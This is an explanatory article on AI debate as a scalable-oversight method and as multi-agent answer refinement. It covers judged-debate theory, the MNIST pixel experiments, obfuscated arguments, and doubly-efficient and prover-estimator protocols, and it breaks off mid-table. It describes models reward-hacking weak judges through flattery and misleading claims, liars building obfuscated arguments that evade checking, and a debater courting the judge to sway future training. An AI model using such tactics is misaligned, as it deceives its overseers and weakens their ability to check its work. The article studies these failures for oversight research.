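# Debate between AI models: as a way to supervise them, and as a way to make groups of agents more reliable

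## What AI debate is and the two purposes it serves

AI debate is a family of methods in which AI models, today mostly large language models, argue over an answer or criticise one another's proposals before anyone settles on a result. Some researchers want debate to help a person or a weaker model supervise a stronger one, while others want it to help a group of models give better answers than its members would give alone.

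When a developer trains a model to write large code changes, an expert could review every change carefully, but the changes are long and training requires a great many of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a second model acts as a hostile reviewer. The reviewing model claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding model responds by tracing the function step by step on that input. The reviewing model then disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the change relies on), claiming that the library does not behave as the coding model assumed. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing model replies that the production environment, where the software runs, has a different version of the library from the one documented.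 A human can then look up the version and rule for whichever model was right, without having read the rest of the change.

That ruling is about one small fact. It is evidence about the whole change only if the reviewing model was trying hard to win and chose the most damaging objection it could find. In that case, the objection's failure is a reason to doubt that a stronger one exists.

Now suppose that three coding agents (models that can edit files and run commands on their own) get the same job, with no human to judge the results. Each agent writes its own version of the change, then reads the other two and revises its own. One might copy a neater fix, and another might add a missing check for empty input after reading a peer's code. After a round or two, the system keeps the version that most of the agents favour. No agent has the task of attacking the others, and none wins. If all three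 relied on the same out-of-date documentation, they could miss the mistake about the library in every round.

### One word for two methods

Researchers call both of these arrangements debate. The code review is a judged debate, in which models argue and a judge, usually weaker than the models, decides the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems. The three coding agents use multi-agent debate. Several models read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote usually decides the final answer. Early versions date from 2023.

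The labels are not standard. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) uses "multi-agent debate" for the whole field and separates debate for oversight from debate for answer generation. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on judged debate, Bowman (2023) warned that people in AI safety use the word "debate" for several different things. Some systems also mix the two forms. In ChatEval, which Qian lists, several models work together to evaluate an answer from another source by discussing it.

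The distinction matters most when interpreting evidence, because a good or bad result for one method does not carry over to the other. Suppose three agents raise their accuracy on a task from 70% to 80% by reading one another's work. The group has become more useful, but a supervisor who cannot check the answers still has no way to tell which fifth of them is wrong. Conversely, a judged debate might lead a weak judge to the right verdict on nearly every question while the debaters learn nothing new.

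The two methods also need different baselines. For multi-agent debate, the baseline is a majority vote, which means taking the most common of several independently produced answers. (When one model gives all the answers, researchers call this self-consistency.) Three agents that answer once and then revise twice produce nine answers, and each revision takes more compute than an initial answer because the agent has to read its peers' work as well as the question. The same compute could produce at least nine independent answers to vote on. An experiment that compares the debating group only with a single answer from a single model cannot separate the benefit of discussion from the benefit of asking more often.

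### Why supervisors need help

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that the supervisor could not do or fully check alone. Bowman described the aim as getting models to reliably answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, and gave the example of asking a model to propose drug candidates for a new disease. A tentative suggestion from a system that is often wrong, for reasons nobody understands, would be of little use there. This aim puts reliability ahead of coverage, so many debates can end without a verdict as long as the judge is right in those that reach one.

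The work that needs checking is growing quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR's statistical fit gives the model a 50% chance of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that update, recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, so the exact length is uncertain.

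Even so, about half of a model's attempts fail at the edge of what it can do, and a supervisor has to find out which ones. Redoing the work would take days for each attempt, and METR notes that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one person couldn't keep up. METR's tasks are also easier to check than most because they come with success criteria that a program can apply, while a research plan or a summary of a long document does not.

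### Who does what in a judged debate

The judge is the human or model that reads the debate and gives the verdict. The proposer is the model that offers an answer, and the critic is the model that assesses or attacks it. Papers use many other names for the proposer and critic, including generator, prover, Alice and Bob.

In some judged debates, both models get an answer to defend, so there is no proposer and critic in this sense. In the design Bowman presented, a human judge faces a question with two possible answers, and each debater is told to argue for one of them. The debaters know something the judge does not, or have a skill the judge lacks, and they must back their factual claims with evidence the judge can inspect, such as a quotation or a piece of code to run. At the end, the judge states how confident they are in each answer. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for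 A receives a small reward and the debater for B a small penalty. A judge who thinks A's debater performed better but never made a complete case can still answer 50–50.

Debate can require a model to defend a false answer. A member of Bowman's audience objected that science relies on peer review, in which an author defends a claim he or she believes, a reviewer probes it, and nobody has to argue in bad faith. Bowman replied that this works because people who offer to defend a claim usually believe it, and that developers should not assume the same of a language model, whose motives may be alien. A criminal trial is a closer comparison, since everyone's motives there are suspect. Bowman acknowledged that open-ended questions would probably require giving models more freedom over which claim to defend. The code review already gives the coding model that freedom, since it can propose any change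 and only the reviewer has a fixed side.

Researchers usually compare judged debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, one model alone argues for an answer before the judge, and it earns its reward only if the judge accepts that answer, true or not. The consultant has the same incentive to persuade as a debater, and some incentive to be helpful, since a judge who notices evasion may rule against it. But no opponent points out what it leaves unsaid. In the coding case, the engineer would have to think to ask about the library version without help.

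### The verdict as a training reward

Judged debate was first proposed as a training method, and it is easiest to understand in light of how developers train models now. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Where a program can check the output, as with the final answer to a mathematics problem, the program can supply the reward. For most other work, the reward has to come from a judgment by a person or a model. In training from human feedback, people rate or compare outputs, and the reward usually comes from a second model that has learned to predict their ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, the reward comes directly from a model's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, think it natural for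 a developer to use the previous generation of a model to judge the next one, which would make the judge weaker than the model it judges.

A model trained by a weaker judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is measured instead of doing the task better. If a judge tends to approve code that comes with long, confident comments, the coding model will learn to write such comments, and its code may get worse. Kenton and colleagues mention flattery, bragging and misleading the user as habits that models develop in this way. The sign of reward hacking is that the reward keeps rising while the judge's verdicts become less accurate. Only someone who has the true answers can see this, so Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics problems with known answers and withheld the answers from both the judge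 and the training.

A critic might counter this by telling the judge what is wrong with the output, but a fixed critic would fall behind as the proposer improved in training. The usual remedy is self-play, in which a developer trains a model by having it compete against copies of itself. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both roles under different instructions, and the two roles divide a fixed reward. The judge gives eight separate verdicts on each debate; if six favour the proposer, the proposer's turn earns 0.75 and the critic's turn earns 0.25. The model can then use any skill it gains in solving problems to find faults in solutions as well. However, this arrangement also creates another way to cheat, because the critic can win with false objections that sound damaging.

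### Debate in training and debate at run time

A developer can hold debates while training a model or each time somebody asks a question. Results for one use do not necessarily apply to the other.

When debate supplies the training reward, the debates end when training does. The coding model may then write changes without a reviewer or judge, and its users depend on what it learned from the reward. The developer pays for the debates once. Debate can also happen at run time, where a company might hold one over every code change before accepting it. These debates don't alter the models. Each verdict determines only whether that change is accepted, and each new change requires several more model calls and some of the judge's time. Multi-agent debate usually takes place at run time.

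At run time, a wrong verdict from the judge lets one bad change through or blocks one good one, but in training, a judge that keeps making the same mistake teaches the model to induce that mistake. Kenton and colleagues add that on tasks without known answers, a developer cannot measure when the model is at its best and stop training there, so the reward has to remain reliable through a long training run.

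The models also differ. Many experiments on judged debate simply ask models to argue, without training them to win debates. A developer can use such an experiment to measure how much a judge gains from reading those models' arguments. Rewarding the models for winning over thousands of rounds would change their arguments, which might become more informative to the judge or merely more persuasive.

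## The debate game and the argument that honesty wins

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a game that a model can play against itself in training. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the answers and statements and decides who wins. The judge might be told to pick the debater who made the most useful true statement.

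The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is always the other's loss, and each gains by exposing the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. But the judge has no independent test of honesty, so the debaters could settle on a consistent set of lies and both be rewarded.

Debaters also choose their own side, so neither has to defend a false answer, as one debater must in the design Bowman presented. The two may even give the same answer and compete to support it better.

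The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lying debater will usually lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training will push both debaters towards true answers. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. For it to hold, the opponent must be able to find the flaw, and the judge must recognise it once the opponent points it out. The debaters must also be about equally strong, because a much stronger liar could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play helps because both debaters are the same model.

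### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska. The judge can't tell from this whether a better destination exists. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, she concedes and Bob wins.

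A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, the weather in each month and every possible reply on each point. With ten possible statements at each of four turns, there would be 10,000 different debates, and the judge reads only one. As in the code review, that one debate can represent the whole tree of arguments if both debaters chose their strongest statement at every turn. If Alice were a weak debater, she might have overlooked a hurricane warning, so the failure of her passport objection would be little evidence for Bali.

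The rules keep the debate on a single path. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten the answer she was defending. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unnatural, especially when the surviving points are more moving than the refuted one. The rule also works badly for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence, since losing one piece changes little. For such cases, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated that confidence.

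The debate stops when one debater gives up, which may be long after the judge first feels sure. In the example, the judge could have been sure of Bali after Bob's answer and sure of Alaska after the passport objection. A developer can ask for the judge's opinion after every statement, and if the opinion is still changing at the end, the debate isn't working.

### From checkable answers to PSPACE

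Irving and colleagues supported their claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The class P contains the problems that such a program can solve alone. If a debater can also give H a proposed solution, H can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Filling in a very large sudoku grid may take an enormous search, but checking a finished grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes.

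A claim that some move wins a board game is harder to check, because the move has to survive every possible reply. An opponent can supply the reply, however. Alice names a move, Bob looks for a reply that defeats it, and if even a perfect Bob finds none, none exists. Allowing more turns gives questions of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

In words, Alice can open with a statement x₀ on the question q and answer any reply Bob makes so that H finally rules in her favour. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the questions on which she can do this make up PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves, and computer scientists think it is far larger than NP.

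Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debaters reach the right answer. The proof is short because a known result puts every PSPACE problem in the alternating form above, which is the form of a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the idea to 1981 work by Chandra and others on contests between provers with unlimited computing power, judged by a verifier with limited computing power.

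The theorem assumes a judge who is chosen to suit the problem and never makes a mistake. It doesn't show that a person could fill that role. It also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call too strong, since a real debater may be unable to find the flaw in an argument it knows to be false. Irving and colleagues themselves present the result only as an analogy.

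### Counting primes by disputing halves

One of their examples is a debate over how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims seven. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left.

| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its halves | Sum the judge checks | Half Bob disputes |
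|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have placed the extra prime somewhere else, but two true counts can't add up to a false total, so Bob would always have had a false half to choose. If she had said six and given the true count for each half, Bob would have ended at a true statement whichever halves he chose.

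The judge checked four sums and one number, without having to count the primes between 1 and 8. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ numbers, the judge would check 100 sums. The debaters' work grows much faster. Alice needs exact counts for ranges far too long to go through number by number, and Bob has to know which of her counts is false.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that the judge can also skip most of the transcript. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. For every problem that the PSPACE theorem covers, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This proof also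 assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether the same result holds for weaker ones is an open problem.

### Whether training would find the honest strategy

By the theorem, an honest winning strategy exists, but a developer still has to train a model to use it. Ideally, training would lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by the success of self-play in Go and chess, but knew of no theory that guarantees it will work. They described one way training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters could become honest and, with no lies to practise on, forget how to refute them. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while.

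Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that learning can fail even in a tiny game. The debaters face the same question repeatedly and must learn from the verdicts which of two answers is right. The proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. After the strong argument, the judge rules for the true answer whatever the critic says, but after the weak argument, the critic's reply decides the verdict. If the proposer sticks with any combination that wins and the critic always concedes, then one time in four the proposer will start with the wrong answer and the weak argument, win, and repeat the error forever.

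If the developer scores the critic by its worst-case losses, the critic has no reason to improve, because every critic loses every round against a perfect proposer. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses that the critic could have avoided. In this game, that limits the expected number of wrong answers to 1.5, however long training lasts. But in another game they constructed, opponents scored this way can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most one mistake. In some games, each wrong verdict can also cause several wrong answers. All of these are constructed worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often language models would get stuck.

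Even optimal debaters might not answer the judge's question. The forum post *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* describes a judge who asks what 2 + 2 is. Alice says 4. Bob instead offers a workable plan for averting a great danger, and argues that rewarding such replies will make future ones more valuable. A judge who cares about consequences might choose Bob. One commenter objected that the judge could mark 4 as correct and use Bob's plan anyway. That works for the plan itself, but the judge might still want to reward Bob to influence later training. Limiting debaters to a fixed set of answers, such as yes and no, removes most of the problem but rules out open-ended questions.

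### Pixels in place of arguments

Language models were too weak in 2018 to test this in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures. The debaters saw a whole handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and the judge saw only the few pixels that the debaters revealed. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the full image stands for more information than a human could take in, and each pixel stands for a point in a discussion.

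The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, in advance to recognise digits from six random non-blank pixels, and then kept it fixed. On random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time. In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits and took turns revealing non-blank pixels until the judge had six. The player whose digit the judge then rated as more likely won. A player could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one. The players were not trained, and a search program chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge.

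The honest player won on 88.9% of the test images. With four pixels, the judge was right 48.2% of the time on random pixels, and the honest player won 85.2% of the debates. If anything, these figures understate the honest player's success, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for every image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

The honest player won much less often when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance: 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In that version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its aim partway through. A liar who must commit to a digit, as Alice must commit to her count of the primes, gives the honest player a single false claim to refute.

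Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only non-blank pixels, so an honest player defending a 5 could not show the judge the gap where an 8 would have ink.

Debate in language differs from this game in ways that matter to whether honesty wins. A debater can make false statements as well as selective ones, and the judge has to understand each statement before deciding whether to believe it. A human judge may also cling to an earlier belief, while a network that reads pixels has none. The researchers also decided in advance who would lie, so the experiment could not show whether debaters who choose their own side would choose the truth.

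Irving and colleagues tried a language game with human players. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal one pixel, which is always genuine. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so his silence amounts to agreement. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small green patch is the cat's eye. Bob calls it a blade of grass, and Alice answers that grass would continue above or below the patch. Bob has to keep inventing details until the two disagree about a single pixel. The honest player tended to win in informal games at OpenAI, which reports that players usually slowed down the judge's questions to be fair to the liar. Neither Irving and colleagues nor OpenAI gives win rates.

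The digit experiment also lacked a comparison with consultancy. Random pixels are a weak baseline, since nobody chose them to help the judge. A later reworking, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, added this comparison on six sets of images, with a judge who saw four of the 36 blocks in each picture. The proposer could claim whichever class it could best defend. With a fixed judge, a consultant that searched for the most persuasive blocks claimed the right class less often than one that showed random blocks, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. Debate avoided most of this loss, but it beat the average of the judge's guesses over all possible sets of four blocks by at most 2.9 points, and that method needs no debaters.

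The experimenters then trained the judge on the evidence that each method produced, and debate no longer had a meaningful advantage. On MNIST, with a judge that saw the claimed digit, both consultancy and the best form of debate reached about 94%. The opponent apparently protected a naive judge from exploitation but didn't add the power that the PSPACE analogy suggests. These images may be a poor test of that power, since random blocks usually indicate the right class already.

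### When the truth loses

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a general model. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is some function of them. Two debaters who can see every feature give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. They then take turns revealing N features each. They have no incentive to lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the liar. The judge knows the probability of every possible world and updates correctly on each feature, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. If the judge's final estimate is f̂, the first debater receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second receives the negative, so the answer closer to the estimate wins.

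The debate reaches the true answer whenever the question depends on at most N features, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If the question depends on even one more feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose the right answer is 1 only if 20 particular features all equal 1. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each debater can reveal ten. If all 20 equal 1, the honest debater reveals ten of them, while the liar reveals features that don't affect the answer. The judge puts the chance that the other ten all equal 1 at 1 in 1,024, and so sides with the liar.

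Now suppose the question is whether an odd number of the 20 features equal 1. The judge assigns this a probability of ½ until seeing every feature, so the best strategy for both debaters is to answer ½, which is always wrong. If the judge instead expects nearly all features to be 0, each newly revealed 1 reverses a confident verdict, and the last speaker has a large advantage.

A liar can also stall. The passport objection to Bali raised a surprising problem with an equally surprising fix, and Bob had to use a turn to explain the fix. A liar with enough such objections can use up the debate, particularly if each one takes several turns to answer.

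The questions about 20 features are hard in this model because a debater can only reveal features one at a time and cannot make claims about groups of them. Both questions become easy under the rules of the prime-counting debate. A liar who says that the features are not all 1 would have to name one that is 0, and the judge would check it. For the odd-or-even question, Alice would state the result for each half of the list, and Bob would pick a half where her result is false. Repeating this would reach a single feature after at most five divisions. Kovařík and Carey leave claims about groups of features out of their model but think them critical to debate's success. The failures in their model are therefore a warning about judges who weigh whatever evidence comes up without holding debaters to their claims.

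Debate brings the judge closer to the truth when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour) by a fixed amount, and each debater presents the strongest pieces for its side. Suppose the odds start out even, the evidence in favour would add 3, 2 and 1, the evidence against would subtract 2 and 0.5, and each debater has time to present two pieces. The judge ends at 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, a probability of about 92%. All the evidence together would give 3.5, or about 97%, and the difference is due entirely to the piece in favour that there was no time to present.

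A developer who doesn't know the right answer can check for errors in the verdict by reversing the speaking order. Kovařík and Carey proved that if optimal debaters bring the judge to 0.2 in one order and 0.8 in the other, the error can reach at least 0.3, half the difference. Order also mattered in the MNIST experiments. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first; with commitment, the figures were 90.4% and 87.4%. A verdict that is the same in both orders may still be wrong. For example, on the odd-or-even question with even odds, the judge ends at ½ in either order.

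## Arguments neither side can check, and protocols designed for them

In the prime-counting debate, Bob won because he always knew which half of Alice's count was false. Suppose instead that he knows her total is wrong but can't tell which half contains the error. He has to guess, and if he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a true statement and Alice wins. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument broken into steps so hard to check that neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know that one exists.

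### The physics debates

The problem turned up in debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 looking for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports the results of further tests of debate with human debaters and judges.

The debaters argued about physics problems. Workers hired online judged the debates badly, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the researchers set an entrance test. To pass, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. People who passed could follow an argument without already knowing the answer.

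Dishonest debaters had many tricks at first, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They dealt with evasive answers by making each debater state separate claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. They dealt with ambiguous wording by adding cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the later part of the debate. An opponent who keeps changing what a word means will then give inconsistent answers. With human debaters, a teammate who has read only the earlier part can stand in for the copy. The researchers found no fix for obfuscated arguments.

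Their method for building one is easiest to follow in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false to both debaters. She then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but Bob can't tell which without working out whether A is true. Alice can support each assertion with two more, using new 50–50 claims in the same way, and exactly one of the resulting four is false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will find it true 99.9% of the time.

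As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build an argument of this sort for every physics question they were studying. In the examples they wrote out, there seemed to be no easy way to find the error without checking every step. They did not systematically test whether other experts could do better, so the evidence comes only from the experience of one group of debaters.

Bob can still say that Alice's argument must contain a flaw somewhere, but she can say the same about his. For example, mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, although nobody has found its factors. Bob says a standard test shows that it is not prime, and he offers a two-step proof that the test is reliable. Alice says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. If Bob could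 reliably tell which of her two claims is false, he could factor the number. Since he can't, he can only answer that one of them must be wrong, and Alice answers that one of his two steps must be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would cause trouble, since Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. They found no such clue in the physics arguments. Honest arguments were also long, with one taking about 30 steps before it was half finished, and a single error could make the whole argument fail. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. An expert may also know the answer by intuition, from having worked through many similar problems, and the judge can't check that intuition.

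They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the argument is wrong. The argument must either be small enough to search or fail only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol in which one debater writes out its entire argument in steps that a human could judge. The human rules only on a step that the other debater disputes.

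Bob can check every step in roughly the time Alice needed to write them all, so he doesn't have to choose one path, and Alice can no longer hide a flaw on another. Whichever side is honest always has a winning strategy, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that strategy takes little more computation than solving the problem honestly. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. The method is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

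This simple version requires that people always give the same answer to the same question. To allow for disagreement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state probabilities. In their example, she reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. She has to estimate the probability that a human rater would agree that the flaw exists, and she says three in four. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters judge whether the flaw exists, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters.

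Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee needs a further condition. If each rater's chance of saying yes to any question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of the final answer being yes must shift by less than K points, for some fixed K. The judge then needs a number of human judgments proportional to K². This saves judgments only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for an argument of 10,000 steps. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol mean that settling one disputed step takes millions of judgments.

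The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything down. In the code review, she would have to document how and why every piece of the change works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. For some problems this is impossible. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model's own reasoning may be short even when the version a human could judge is far too long for the model to produce.

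The judge, by contrast, has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time*, the February 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which Bob names one faulty gate in a circuit, also proves that the judge could hardly read less. If the right answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. This is because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can look at only about a million different places across all possible debates. With fewer bits, some parts of the input would go unread in every possible debate, even though the answer depends on them. Reading places at random and accepting an error rate of up to one third reduces this minimum by at most three bits.

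### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, goes back to zooming in on one part of a large argument but doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover. Bob is the estimator, and his only task is to say how likely each claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the moves as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes.
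2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses.
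5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues on it from step 2. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one and show that his estimate is wrong, but she will most likely pick a true one, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Her reward gets smaller as his error does, so hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

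A code reviewer often can't find a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. If Bob is reviewing Alice's code, she then has to supply enough tests to show that it probably works, even if he doubts each test individually.

An honest Alice also needs protection from a Bob who gives low probabilities to everything. If he gives a true claim a low probability, he must either continue until the human verdict contradicts him or switch in some round to accurate probabilities that conflict with his earlier ones. The available reward grows each round, so Alice gains more when Bob is caught than she lost in earlier rounds.

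Alice is guaranteed an expected payoff of at least a known minimum, whatever Bob does, if she answers correctly and can support her answer with a stable argument whose sub-claims she can also answer. If she often answers wrongly, some version of Bob, using not much more computation than she does, can push her average payoff below that minimum. A developer could therefore tell from Alice's average payoff whether training had worked.

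The first published version of this theorem was wrong, because of the way it defined stability. The version of July 2026 includes a corrected definition and credits three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, with finding and fixing the error. The original definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others. The new one limits changes in marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim taken alone. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

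each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε ⇒ the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε

This has to hold however the errors are related. A low ρ means a robust argument. If a conclusion needs all of ten sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10. This is because, if exactly one sub-claim is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails.

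Such an argument fails in this protocol even when it is true. Bob can give each of the ten sub-claims a 90% chance and still say the conclusion is false, because exactly one of them might be wrong. Even an honest Alice can show only that he is off by 10 percentage points on some sub-claim. He would give the same probabilities to an obfuscated false argument, so the payoffs can't distinguish the two. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting true arguments. Alice needs only one stable way of supporting her answer, but for some questions she may not have one. Mathematical proofs are an obvious case, since one false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such parts of an argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and debate the less exact claims.

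The theorem's bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few sub-claims at a time. The proof also doesn't provide a usable way to build Bob. It starts with an arbitrary set of probabilities and corrects them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, but every correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. The proof therefore establishes that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but it doesn't show that training would find him.

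### Rejecting an argument as too sensitive

The three researchers who corrected the theorem then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). It replaces Bob's probabilities with a right to object. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Her answers must lead to her conclusion under a rule the debaters agreed on in advance, such as a majority vote. If a few errors among her answers could overturn the conclusion, Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one sub-claim at random and the debate continues on it. After a set number of levels, a human judges the last sub-claim.

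Suppose that Alice's claim is true if a majority of 99 papers are sound and support it, and she says that 66 do. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it and she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which 17, because if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about a quarter, of finding a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single lie may be enough to make a false claim look true, and a random check would find it one time in 50.

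The sensitivity of a step, also written ρ, is the reciprocal of this chance, so it is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. For other combining rules, Bob finds the sensitivity by solving a linear program (a standard kind of optimisation problem), which also gives him the probability with which he should draw each sub-claim. Computer scientists call the sensitivity fractional block sensitivity. It is the same as the ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so the new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate.

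The chances multiply from level to level. Suppose each paper's soundness depends on 99 further sub-claims with the same margin, and each of those on 99 more. The table gives the lowest chance of ending at a lie when the top claim is false.

| Sub-claims said to be true at each level | Fewest lies behind a false claim | Chance that one random check hits a lie | Chance after three levels |
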